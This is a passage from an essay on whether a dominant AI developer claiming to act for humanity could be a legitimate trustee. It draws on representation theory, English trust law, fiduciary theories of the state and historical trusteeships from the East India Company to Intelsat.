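| A lawyer defending a client | The client's | Mostly the lawyer's | A great deal |
| A dominant developer acting for humanity | Everyone's | Its own | Very little, if nobody can punish it |

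Burke and the developer get the same answers here, but for different reasons. Burke did not let the risk of losing his seat sway him, whereas the developer would face no such risk. Voters may well want a representative who ignores threats, as long as they can choose someone whose judgement they trust and replace her if they were wrong. People outside the developer could not choose or replace it.

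### Representatives whom nobody elected

A developer that claimed to act for humanity would be more like a charity than a member of Parliament. In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", suggesting that the anti-poverty charity had no right to speak for the world's poor. Several political theorists have tried to answer the question.

Saward's *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (2016) starts from the "representative claim", a claim to represent someone's interests or to know what represents them. Anyone can make such a claim, but it gains democratic legitimacy to the extent that the people it concerns keep accepting it while they could openly refuse. If few people accept the claim when they are free to choose, that counts against it. Widespread apparent acceptance shows much less when people are not free to refuse.

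A dominant developer would find this test difficult to pass. The people concerned would include everyone its AI affected, and most of them might never have used it. Customers' acceptance would also be hard to interpret. A hospital that could not treat patients without the developer's model could not realistically reject the developer's claims, and its staff might rely on the same model for information about the company. Saward considers a system of representation less likely to be legitimate when one source of claims dominates it.

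Where people cannot judge a claim freely, Saward's second-best test is to favour those who are working to give them that freedom. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, a Nigerian writer who died for his campaigning, and Aung San Suu Kyi, who opposed Burma's military rulers. Suu Kyi is now a weaker example, because in 2019, as the country's civilian leader, she went to the International Court of Justice to defend it against an accusation of genocide. Someone who works for other people's freedom while weak may behave differently in power, and this is also a reason to be cautious about developers' present promises.

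Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* distinguishes the people a self-appointed representative claims to speak for from the people who can authorise it and hold it to account. The singer Bono claims to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but he seeks authorisation from the members of ONE, a campaign he co-founded that claims to have more than 7 million members. If few of those members are the Africans he claims to speak for, the relationship may be paternalistic, with others deciding what is good for these Africans without asking them. Bono may still do them good, but not in a recognisably democratic way.

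A developer that spoke for humanity would take its authority from its shareholders, its board and perhaps its home government, so very few of the people it claimed to speak for would have any part in authorising it. Montanaro's theory was meant for campaigners, who can affect others mainly through publicity and persuasion, while a dominant developer could do much more.

### Rubenstein's test of misused power

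Many organisations would deny that they represent anyone. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of international campaigning groups claimed to speak for people or organisations in poor countries. It is hard to accuse a group of representing people badly when it denies representing them at all, so Rubenstein asks instead whether it has misused its power.

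Her main example is an American law of 2010 on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two campaigning groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write the section that made companies show that their minerals had not paid for the war there. Critics had warned that mining companies would move their operations elsewhere and leave tens of thousands of Congolese miners without work. Congolese organisations later estimated that the law had seriously harmed between 5 and 12 million miners and dependants, though ENOUGH disputes this view of its effects. Rubenstein thinks that campaigners in this position can misuse power in several ways, including these:

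- They can damage the basic interests of poor or marginalised people, as the two groups probably did if the critics are right.
- They can displace people with a better claim to be heard. The two groups helped decide who spoke at an official discussion of the new rules, which left less room for Congolese organisations. This would have been a misuse even if the law had worked well.
- They can build up or keep a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in others' lives. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civic leader, was not very happy with the two groups but was ready to work with them because they were so influential.

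The last of these is close to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does.

Rubenstein contrasts this case with a 2011 report in which Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations accused Ghana's health insurance authority of greatly overstating how many people it covered. The authority attacked the report as sloppy and foreign, Ghanaians argued about it, and the authority eventually changed how it counted. Oxfam was unelected, but Ghana's working democracy limited its influence.

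Montanaro gives a reason to keep calling such groups representatives. Otherwise, people may conclude that the groups owe duties only to their donors or shareholders. That danger is real for a company, but Rubenstein's test still seems better suited to a dominant developer. The test would apply even if the developer said that it only sells software and has never claimed to represent anyone. It would count against a developer that drew up rules for everyone's AI while parliaments were still debating them, even if the rules were good. Rubenstein thinks campaigners should often step back and support those who could represent people better.

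The test mostly tells the powerful what to avoid, however. The law of trusts is more demanding.

### How a trust works in law

Suppose a woman leaves a block of flats to her friend Ruth, on trust for her three young grandchildren. The woman is the settlor, the person who creates the trust. Ruth is the trustee and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. Ruth becomes the legal owner and can let or repair the flats, but only for the children's benefit. The will sets the terms, for example that the rent pays for the children's education and that they share the flats once the youngest is 25.

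English law, on which many other countries have modelled their own, gives Ruth a duty of loyalty. She must act for the children and stay out of situations where her own interests conflict with theirs, so she cannot let a flat to her son at half the usual rent. Her duty of care requires her to manage the building sensibly, for example by insuring it. She must also keep accounts and let the beneficiaries see them. A court can remove her if the children would be better off with another trustee, even if she has stolen nothing.

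The rule against trustees profiting from their position is stricter than most people would expect. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and his profits to the child, even though the child could not have obtained the lease otherwise.

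In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor advised a trust that held shares in a badly run company. He and one of the beneficiaries bought a controlling stake with their own money and turned the company round. They acted honestly, and the trust made a large profit on its shares. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still ruled by three votes to two that they had to give up the profit on their own shares, because they had used information from the trust without proper consent. They received generous payment for their work. A developer that claimed to be a trustee could not justify its profits merely by showing that humanity had gained too.

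### Whether a developer could meet the legal test

The elements of Ruth's trust can be compared with the position of a dominant developer that says it acts for humanity.

| Element | Ruth's trust | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The grandmother | None, unless the developer appoints itself |
| What the trustee holds | A block of flats | Its AI, and the power this gives it over others |
| Terms | The will | A mission that the developer wrote |
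| Beneficiaries | Three grandchildren | More than 8 billion people, and later generations |
| Profit from the position | Only what the will or the law allows | Whatever customers will pay, unless a law or its own rules set a limit |
| Accounts | Open to the beneficiaries | What it chooses to publish or the law makes it publish |
| Who can remove the trustee | A court | Its owners or its board, or a government that is still stronger |

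A developer needs no separate settlor to hold its shares or its model on trust, because an owner can declare herself trustee of her own property. But it could not give itself authority over people outside the company this way, just as Ruth could not make herself trustee of her neighbour's house. The grandchildren did not choose Ruth, but their grandmother could appoint her because she had the right to give away her own flats. Nobody has a right to govern humanity that they could give to a developer.

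If someone starts managing a trust without being appointed, courts call him a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee by his own wrongdoing. They hold him to a trustee's duties but do not treat him as properly appointed. A developer that took charge of humanity's future could similarly owe everyone a trustee's duties and still have no right to be in charge.

The terms would cause more trouble. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1805), a woman had left money for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved of. The court held that the trust failed because no judge could have told whether the bishop was keeping to it. "The benefit of humanity" is hardly more precise. A private trust can also fail because it has too many beneficiaries. In 1986 an English court rejected one for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire because there were about 2.5 million of them, too many for the trust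 to work.

Vague terms matter more when the beneficiaries disagree about what is good for them. Suppose a developer could deliver new cancer treatments five years sooner, but only by releasing a model that would put millions of drivers out of work. Patients and drivers might want opposite things, and the developer would be trustee for both. Trustees often serve people whose interests conflict. In a pension fund, retired members may want safe investments while younger ones prefer growth, and the trustees must treat both fairly. But all the members want money, and the fund's rules set out what each is entitled to, whereas humanity has no such rules for weighing a patient's life against a driver's job.

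A more modest trustee could limit itself to basic interests that nearly everyone shares, such as safety, food and health, and leave other decisions to governments and voters. Its duties would be much clearer, though even basic interests can conflict, as with the patients and drivers. The developer would also have to leave much of its power unused.

A trust also needs someone who can enforce it in court. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), Lord Justice Millett said that there is no trust if the beneficiaries have no rights they can enforce against the trustees. Charitable trusts are a partial exception because they can serve a broad public purpose without particular beneficiaries. In England the attorney general, a government law officer, can enforce them. A charitable trust is probably the nearest legal category for a promise to benefit humanity, but it would leave one country's official to protect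 everyone's interests. OpenAI states in its charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, yet when Elon Musk sued over its mission, he did so as a co-founder and donor. An ordinary person would probably lack standing, the legal right to bring such a complaint.

Trusteeship doesn't generally treat people like children, though the example of the grandchildren may suggest it does. Pension savers are competent adults who use trustees because they cannot all manage the fund themselves. In English law, the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) also allows adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property to end the trust and take it, even if the trustee thinks this unwise. Humanity could not use that rule, because everyone would have to agree, including people not yet born. Unless someone else had the power to end the developer's trusteeship, it would be more paternalistic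 than an ordinary trust for adults.

### Public power as a trust

Trustees belong to a larger group that lawyers call fiduciaries. A fiduciary holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as guardians and company directors also do. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that states are fiduciaries too. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

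1. Some people have power over others who cannot control how they use it. Parents have such power over a child who never agreed to be born.
2. People are moral equals, so nobody may hold this kind of power over others for his own ends. It can be rightful only if the holder uses it on their behalf and under law.
3. A state has power of this kind over everyone subject to it, whether or not they consented.
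4. A state that enslaves or tortures people therefore breaks the terms on which it has authority at all.

The theory uses this reasoning to explain why international law allows no exceptions to its bans on slavery, torture and genocide.

The theory does not require consent, which a developer might welcome, but it does require law to authorise the power. International law recognises a state as the government of its territory, subject to duties, while a company's registration only allows it to do business. The theory would therefore fit a state's AI project fairly well in its dealings with that state's own people, and might fit a consortium that many states had created by treaty. For a company that became dominant by itself, the theory supports duties much better than it supports a right to decide.

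Seth Davis argued in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014) that private-law duties do not carry over well to politics. Loyalty works as a standard in private law because a court can identify the beneficiaries and what the trustee should do for them. Officials serve millions of people with conflicting aims, and a judge who decided which policy was loyal to all of them would be making policy herself. Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that a duty to many people takes a different form, which requires the state to treat them fairly and give proper weight to each person's interests, much as trustees must be even-handed between beneficiaries.

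That answer works for some cases. A court could stop a developer from cutting off one ethnic group without deciding what is best for humanity. It would be much harder for the court to decide whether the developer should have used its computing power on cancer or malaria, and most of a dominant developer's important choices would be of that kind.

Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raised a different difficulty in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016). They argued that a fiduciary must consider the beneficiary's interests in the right way and for the right reasons, so good results alone are not enough. Much of public and international law, however, requires only that states comply. A government that refrains from torture purely because it fears sanctions obeys the law but is not loyal to its prisoners. Criddle and Fox-Decent defended the fiduciary theory of international law in a reply the same year.

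Even if Leib and Galoob are right about states, their point is useful for judging developers. A company that treats people well because regulators are watching may stop when it no longer has to fear them, while a loyal one would continue. The difference would matter most if a developer had a decisive strategic advantage, and outsiders could not reliably tell beforehand which kind of company it was.

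### Duties to foreigners

The people most exposed to a dominant developer might live in other countries. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) argued that states have duties to foreigners as well as to their own citizens. In his analogy, a state was once like the owner of a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but is now more like one of two hundred families in a crowded block of flats that nobody can leave.

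Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, gave three arguments for these duties. People cannot run their own lives if foreign governments shape those lives without listening to them. All people have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

Benvenisti derives only minimal duties from this. States must consider how their policies affect foreigners, give those affected a voice, and accommodate them when the state would lose nothing by it, or even at some loss in a catastrophe. They may still put their own citizens first. Under these duties, the US government could have decided to protect Americans when it cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it should have considered those users beforehand and given them some way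 to object, even if only afterwards.

European empires also called themselves trustees for the peoples they ruled, and Benvenisti acknowledges that states have often used "humanity" to disguise colonial rule. Benvenisti replies that a trustee's duties only limit states. They give foreigners a voice in a powerful state's decisions but give that state no new right to intervene abroad. This is convincing for states, whose authority at home Benvenisti accepts from the start. A developer that cited the theory to justify taking power would be using it for the opposite purpose.

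Another difficulty arises only with the most powerful rulers. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti quotes the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, who asks how a sovereign can be subject to law if it is the highest authority and answers to no other. National governments partly solve this by dividing power, so that a court can rule against a minister. Ruth's trust works because a judge can remove her. A singleton could set up its own courts, but they would restrain it only if it could not overrule or abolish them.

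### The climate opinion and people not yet born

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law required of states on climate change, including for the sake of future generations. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the court linked fairness between generations to the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", whose task is to preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

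In 1984 the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss had already proposed a "planetary trust", under which each generation would leave the planet in no worse condition than it found it. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* describes the present generation as both trustee and beneficiary. That arrangement is legal in an ordinary trust, but it tempts the trustee to favour itself.

The phrase had limited legal effect. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing law and said it was not a separate obligation within the climate treaties. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, complains that the court avoided saying whether states owe duties to future people. Only the court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, concluded that they do. Lawrence also fears that governments will simply state that they have considered future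 generations and then continue as before. A developer could likewise add a paragraph about humanity to every model announcement without changing its plans.

In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) sees a "striking convergence" between the opinion and the 2013 theory. Both reject the view that a state is responsible only to its own people. But the theory was mainly about what states owe foreigners alive today, while the court's sentence is about what one generation owes the next.

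People who do not yet exist cannot tell a trustee what they want or complain about what it does. Courts have found ways around part of this problem. Since 1958 English judges have been able to approve changes to a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries if the changes would benefit them. Lawrence notes that the European Court of Human Rights relaxed its rules on standing in a 2024 climate policy case, brought by a Swiss association of older women, partly because future generations cannot take part in today's decisions. Saward mentions a proposal for proxies to represent the unborn in parliament.

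A proxy still has to guess what future people will want. For the climate, the guess is fairly safe, because nearly everyone will want enough food and tolerable temperatures. It is much less safe for transformative AI, because future people might be glad or horrified that machines raised and taught them, and their view would depend partly on what the machines had taught them. A developer in charge of that teaching could leave its beneficiaries content without having served them well. This is a reason to leave later generations able to change course, whatever the present one thinks is best for them.

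The court's phrase describes present generations as the trustees. The developer's staff are a tiny part of those generations, so the phrase does not support a developer that wants to be humanity's only trustee. In English law, the trustees of a private trust must normally act unanimously. Humanity could never do that, but one trustee who decided everything without asking the others would be in breach of trust.

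## How companies and states that governed as trustees behaved

Ruth, the trustee of the block of flats, has to show the grandchildren her accounts, and a court can remove her. Companies and states have also promised to use their power over whole peoples for those peoples' benefit, but courts could seldom hold them to it.

### The East India Company

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The company was mainly a trading business for its first 150 years. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor, who had lost most of his power, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company, which had shareholders in London, now governed one of the richest parts of India.

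The rains failed in Bengal in 1769. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that the resulting famine had killed at least a third of the population, though some historians think this too high. He also reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because its agents had kept the revenue up by force.

Olson's "stationary bandit", a ruler who expects to stay, would have taken less than the East India Company did in Bengal, so that there would be people left to tax the next year. The company could expect to stay for decades, but the young men who ran it there hoped to go home rich within a few years. Burke called them "birds of prey and passage" in *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*. An organisation can have a stake in the prosperity of the people it governs, which Olson calls an "encompassing interest", without the people who act for it sharing that stake.

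Nine years earlier Burke had told Bristol's voters that he owed them his judgement. He was now supporting a bill to put the company under seven commissioners whom Parliament would name. The company's defenders replied that it had paid for its charter and that Parliament could not take back what it had sold. Burke agreed that it had paid, several times over. His answer ran roughly as follows:

1. Magna Carta protects people by restraining power. The company's charter did the opposite, because it created power and a monopoly.
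2. People are equal by nature, so anyone who has power over others must use it ultimately for their benefit. Such power is "in the strictest sense a trust".
3. Every trustee must be accountable, and a trust must end if its holder departs too far from its purpose.
4. The company got its powers from Parliament, so it must answer to Parliament, which had sold its authority but not its control.

Burke thought abuse justified taking over the company only if it was serious and habitual, affected something important, and could not be cured under the company's existing constitution. Lesser abuses were not enough, since all governments commit some.

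The fourth step leaves a gap because the people of India were the beneficiaries, but only Parliament could enforce the trust, and Indians could not vote for Parliament. Burke knew how weak this made them. Men who had made fortunes in India came home, married into good families, entered Parliament and lent money to landowners. A reformer would hurt these men, who could take revenge, to help Indians who could not even thank him.

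The Commons passed the bill, but the House of Lords rejected it after George III let peers know that he would regard its supporters as his enemies. Some of the opposition was reasonable, because the commissioners were political friends of the government and would have controlled many well-paid jobs. A milder law in 1784 created a Board of Control, whose members came from the government and could read and change the company's orders to India. The company kept control of most appointments.

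Burke then pursued Hastings by impeachment, in which the Commons prosecutes an official before the Lords. The charges included extorting money from the Raja of Benares and from the mother and grandmother of the ruler of Oudh. The trial opened in 1788 and ended in 1795, when the 29 peers who voted acquitted Hastings on every charge. Historians have mostly judged him less harshly than Burke did. The trial may have made later governors more careful, but it was a poor way to enforce a trust, since it took seven years and only British politicians could start it. From 1774 Indians could sue company employees in a royal court in Calcutta, but in 1781 Parliament barred the court from hearing cases about tax collection or the governor-general's official acts.

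Parliament took control of the East India Company in stages, mostly at the charter renewals every twenty years, when MPs investigated the company before deciding what to allow. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India. In 1833 it stopped the company from trading but let it keep governing as trustee for the Crown. Shareholders kept a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid from Indian taxes. The Crown took over in 1858, after a great rebellion.

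In the eighty-five years after Parliament's first serious attempt to regulate it, the East India Company conquered most of India. It also became less corrupt, partly because reformers gave officials high salaries and banned them from trading privately, but the same reformers kept Indians out of senior posts. A government could license a dominant AI developer for a fixed period and investigate it before each renewal, as Parliament did with the company. That would probably help the government's own voters more than anyone else.

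### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, although his government did not. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association to bring science to central Africa and end the slave trade there. Several bodies with similar names followed. The last, the International Association of the Congo, was international only in name, since Leopold controlled it. Its agents, led by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, collected hundreds of treaties in which chiefs gave up land or authority by marking documents they could not read.

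The United States and the main European powers recognised the association as a government in 1884 and 1885. At a conference in Berlin that winter, the powers with influence in the region promised to protect its people, help suppress slavery and keep trade free. They also planned an international commission that could have overseen part of this, but never set it up. The Belgian parliament let Leopold rule the Congo in his own name and took no responsibility for it, so nobody had the job of checking whether he kept his promises.

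By 1890 Leopold had spent much of his fortune on the Congo. Then bicycle and car tyres created a demand for rubber, which grew wild there. Leopold claimed all land outside villages and fields for the state, and his officials forced people to gather rubber on it. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands met the quota. Officers often required soldiers to bring back a hand for each bullet they fired, to prove that they had not wasted ammunition, and some soldiers cut hands off the living. Nobody had counted the population, so estimates of its decline range from about 1 million to 10 million. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths.

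In 1896, after some criticism, Leopold appointed six missionaries to a commission for protecting the inhabitants. It rarely met, and its members worked far from the main rubber districts.

The people who exposed Leopold had no official duty to supervise the Congo. George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, travelled up the river and published an open letter to him in 1890. Missionaries photographed mutilated children. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping firm, noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back with guns and ammunition but few goods to trade. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber. In 1903 the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled inland to investigate and confirmed the abuses. Leopold then sent three judges, who reported in 1905 that the critics were largely right.

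Before Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908, Leopold burned most of the Congo state's records. Under the terms of the transfer, he was to receive 50 million francs from the Congo in gratitude for his sacrifices. The historian Jules Marchal estimated that he had already made about 220 million francs.

Exposure took 18 years to work, counting from Williams's letter, and it worked because Britain and Belgium were both strong enough to put pressure on Leopold. Morel learned what was happening from shipping records, without ever visiting the Congo, and his method is still useful. Outsiders might use a secretive developer's purchases of chips and electricity to estimate roughly how much AI it was running, but they would learn very little about what the AI was doing.

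### The League of Nations mandates

After the First World War, the victors wanted to keep the German and Ottoman territories they had occupied. President Woodrow Wilson opposed annexation, so they agreed to govern the territories as "mandates" on behalf of the new League of Nations. The League's founding treaty called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilization". Seven states governed fourteen mandates. The treaty treated those in the Middle East as almost ready for independence, while South Africa could govern South West Africa, now Namibia, much as part of its own territory.

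Each government had to send an annual report to the League's Permanent Mandates Commission, many of whose members had governed colonies themselves. The commission questioned officials about the reports, and HistoryCast's *Genf 1920* describes how some governors had to travel to Geneva to answer. But the commission could not punish anyone and did not inspect the territories. Inhabitants could petition it only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments.

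The historian Susan Pedersen wrote *The Guardians* (2015), a history of the League of Nations mandate system. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), she says that governments did not generally treat mandates better than colonies. The main difference, in her view, was that governments ruling mandates had to defend their rule in public before other countries, which gradually changed what those countries would accept. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, petitions rarely won redress but created publicity that occasionally changed a government's policy.

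The best examples of good conduct by trustees are modest. Greenberg, in *A World Made Safe for Empire*, reports that Belgium finally provided some food during a famine in Rwanda that its own forced labour system had helped cause. But colonial officials mostly went on as before and learned to describe their actions in the language of the sacred trust. Greenberg doubts that the debates in Geneva made much difference to people living under the mandates.

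Even when the commission worked conscientiously, it shared many of the governments' prejudices. Western Samoa had representative institutions and nearly universal literacy, and in the 1920s a large movement there demanded self-government. Pedersen says that only one member, the Spaniard Leopoldo Palacios, saw how much the movement resembled national movements in Europe. The others thought that agitators had misled a simple people. Inspectors who share the trustee's background may believe its excuses too easily.

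One mandate, Iraq, became an independent state through the League, mainly because the trusteeship no longer suited Britain. By 1929 Britain was tired of the cost of ruling Iraq and of answering to the League. It proposed independence on terms that let it keep its military bases and its control of oil production. The commission objected because it thought Iraqis were not ready to govern themselves. Britain made some concessions, including weak guarantees for minorities, and Iraq joined the League in 1932. The next year Iraqi soldiers massacred members of one of those minorities, the Assyrians.

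### Who could enforce the mandate for South West Africa

The League dissolved in 1946. The other states with mandates in Africa and the Pacific put them under a new United Nations system, but South Africa refused to do this with South West Africa. It stopped sending reports and extended apartheid to the territory. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate was still in force and that the UN should supervise it. South Africa ignored this advice, which was not binding.

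Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued in November 1960 to get a binding judgment. In 1962 the court decided by one vote that it could hear the case. In July 1966, after a death, an illness and a withdrawal had changed the bench, the judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote to reject the claim.

According to the International Court of Justice's summary of *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), the mandate gave members of the League some rights of their own, which they could sue over. South Africa's duties toward the inhabitants, however, were owed to the League as a whole, so only the League could enforce them. The judges in the majority accepted that this might leave nobody entitled to demand that South Africa keep its promises, but said that a court could not invent a right merely because the lack of one had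 bad consequences. They also held that international law did not let any member of a community sue in the public interest.

The decision caused an outcry, which the International Commission of Jurists' *Judgment of the International Court of Justice on South West Africa (1966)* describes as worldwide. At a meeting of AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, Pakistan's delegate complained that the court had dismissed such a case on a technical ground.

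The majority had one good practical argument. If every member could sue, a government might have to deal with the conflicting views of 40 or 50 states. A developer with 8 billion beneficiaries would have the same problem on a much larger scale. But a court can organise complaints instead of forbidding them, by combining similar claims and giving one ruling, as this court had done when it joined the two countries' cases.

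The UN General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate over South West Africa (now Namibia) over in October 1966. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence there was illegal and it had to leave. The judges reasoned that a party may end an agreement when the other side seriously breaks it, and that South Africa could not keep its powers under the mandate while rejecting its duties. Edmund Burke had made a similar argument about the East India Company.

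The court had ended South Africa's legal title but had no way to force its army out, and South Africa stayed another nineteen years. Namibia became independent in 1990, after a long guerrilla war, sanctions and fighting between South African and Cuban forces in Angola.

The rules on standing have since loosened, at least for states. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ruled that Gambia could bring a genocide case against Myanmar even though the alleged victims were not Gambian. Individuals still cannot bring cases there.

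### Trusteeships with an end

The UN's trusteeship system covered eleven territories. *Mandatory Statehood in the Making* (Pedersen, 2015) describes Ralph Bunche's part in designing it. Bunche, an American political scientist, had written a doctoral thesis comparing French mandates with French colonies.

The new system corrected several faults of the old one. The UN's founding treaty made self-government or independence the system's aim. Half of the states on the Trusteeship Council, which supervised the system, had no trust territories. The council sent missions to the territories every few years, and petitioners could appear before it in New York. In 1954 one mission suggested that Tanganyika could be independent within 20 to 25 years, and Britain, which governed it, objected. Julius Nyerere, a schoolteacher who led the independence movement, went to New York the next year to argue his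 case, and Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

Italy had a fixed term of ten years to prepare its former colony of Somaliland for independence, and it left on time in 1960. All eleven trusteeships ended, the last when Palau became independent in 1994.

A trustee with an end date has to prepare the beneficiaries to manage without it, and its success is fairly easy to judge. One with no end date can always say that the beneficiaries are not ready, as the mandates commission said of the Samoans. But an end date can also encourage a trustee to take what it can before leaving, like the king who seized the merchant's ship.

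Something similar happened on Nauru, a small Pacific island that Australia governed on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The three countries mined its phosphate and sold it cheaply to their own farmers. By independence in 1968, they had mined about a third of the island and left much of that land unusable. Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1993 Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars. Only states can sue in that court, so Nauruans could not use it against their trustee until the trust had ended.

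UN supervision was also weak when the trustee was powerful. The United States governed the Marshall Islands as trustee and tested nuclear weapons there. After fallout from a hydrogen bomb injured islanders in 1954, Marshallese leaders asked the UN to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the tests continued until 1958.

### Intelsat

Intelsat supplied a service and did not govern anyone, but it began with one country far ahead of its partners. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose partners because it wanted the goodwill of developing countries during the Cold War and because a satellite was of little use without ground stations abroad. European governments considered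 building a rival system but lacked the technology.

In 1964 the United States and its partners signed an interim agreement to provide satellite communications "for the benefit of all nations of the world". The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company that Congress had created, would manage the system. Its share of the votes, as the American member, was 61%, according to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the remaining 15 countries 18.4% between them. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% in total, with every founder giving up the same fraction of its share. The American share could therefore never fall below

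61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

That was enough for the United States to win ordinary votes alone. But it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and prices. Britain and France together had enough, while Britain and Canada, with 12.15%, fell just short. For some decisions about the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

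The agreement also gave the other members ways to check the manager. They could inspect its accounts, and it had to give their representatives the information they needed. Its management fee was one of fourteen matters that needed their consent. The members had also agreed to set up a tribunal for legal disputes. COMSAT still did well, and the history of its first ten years lists a first operating profit and a first dividend.

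The United States also agreed to renegotiate. The members had to consider permanent arrangements by 1969 and aimed to have them in force by 1970. The talks lasted until 1971, and the new agreement took effect only in February 1973. The old rules applied until then, so the United States could have gained by delaying further.

Under the new treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but it could not block a decision that all but three board members supported. Every country had one vote in an assembly that heard complaints, and customers who were not members could complain through the board. COMSAT's contract as manager would end after six years.

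Intelsat charged all customers the same price for the same service, so when competition later forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Rich countries gradually lost interest in the arrangement, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. Forethought has proposed a similar body to build AGI, in which the United States would have 52% of the votes.

### How the four cases compare

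The table separates the mandates from the UN trusteeships because their rules differed so much.

| Trustee | Outside inspection | Could the beneficiaries complain? | End date | Trustee's own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Parliament, from London | In a Calcutta court, but not about taxes | Charter renewals every twenty years | Dividends, from Indian taxes after 1833 |
| Leopold in the Congo | None that worked | No | None | A personal fortune |
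| States with League mandates | Annual reports, no visits | Only through the government itself | None fixed | Varied, with few limits |
| States with UN trusteeships | Reports and visits | Yes, in writing or in person | Independence as the aim, and a date for Somaliland | Phosphate on Nauru, weapons tests in the Pacific |
| United States in Intelsat, 1964 | Members could inspect the accounts | Member states could vote and go to a tribunal | Renegotiation due by 1970 | COMSAT's fee, with other members' consent |

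Inspection achieved little by itself. The mandates commission read thousands of pages of reports, but the mandates were no better governed than colonies. The commission could have done more if the inhabitants had been able to use its findings to win a case or remove an official. Intelsat's members, by contrast, could inspect the accounts and then vote on the budget.

How well the right to complain worked also depended on who held it. Parliament and the League of Nations claimed to protect people who had no seat in either, but both were slow to do so. Parliament put Britain's interests first, and a state with a mandate could veto decisions against it if it sat on the League's council. Intelsat's members complained on their own behalf, and the United States needed their ground stations. That need may have protected them more than the rules did, as a similar dependence had protected Canada within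 the British Empire.

Intelsat is a poor guide to what good rules would have done for Bengal or the Congo, because its members were governments, most of them rich, that could hire lawyers and engineers and could leave the organization. The people who made telephone calls over its satellites had no vote, but losing a call to bad service was a far smaller harm than the deaths in the Congo.

Attitudes also changed along with the rules between the earlier and later cases. Intelsat's founders negotiated when few people still defended empire. The end of the trusteeships looks less impressive when compared with that of ordinary colonial rule. The Belgian Congo became independent in 1960, two years before Rwanda and Burundi, which Belgium governed under UN supervision. The French trust territories of Togo and Cameroon became independent in the same year as most of France's African colonies. Tanganyika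 became independent slightly before Uganda and Kenya, its British-ruled neighbours, so the UN may have made some difference there, but nationalist movements and the weakness of the European powers probably mattered more.

The Congo shows that a public promise of trusteeship, even with other governments' approval, is not enough to protect people. Four cases like these cannot establish which safeguard works best.

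They also don't include the situation that would matter most with transformative AI, in which the trustee is stronger than everyone who might remove it. Parliament could abolish the East India Company, and Belgium could annex Leopold's colony, because both were stronger than the trustee. South Africa was much weaker than the countries that condemned it, yet it held on for 19 years after the court told it to leave, because none of them would make the sacrifices needed to force it out. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such a ruling even if every government were willing to make those sacrifices.

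## What makes unelected power legitimate and accountable

Leopold's rule over the Congo is easy to condemn because he governed it so badly. A kind and competent developer would be a harder case. Suppose it cured diseases, prevented wars, kept little money for itself and made fewer mistakes than any government, but the people whose lives it changed never chose it. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have a right to rule them, because they disagree about where such a right comes from.

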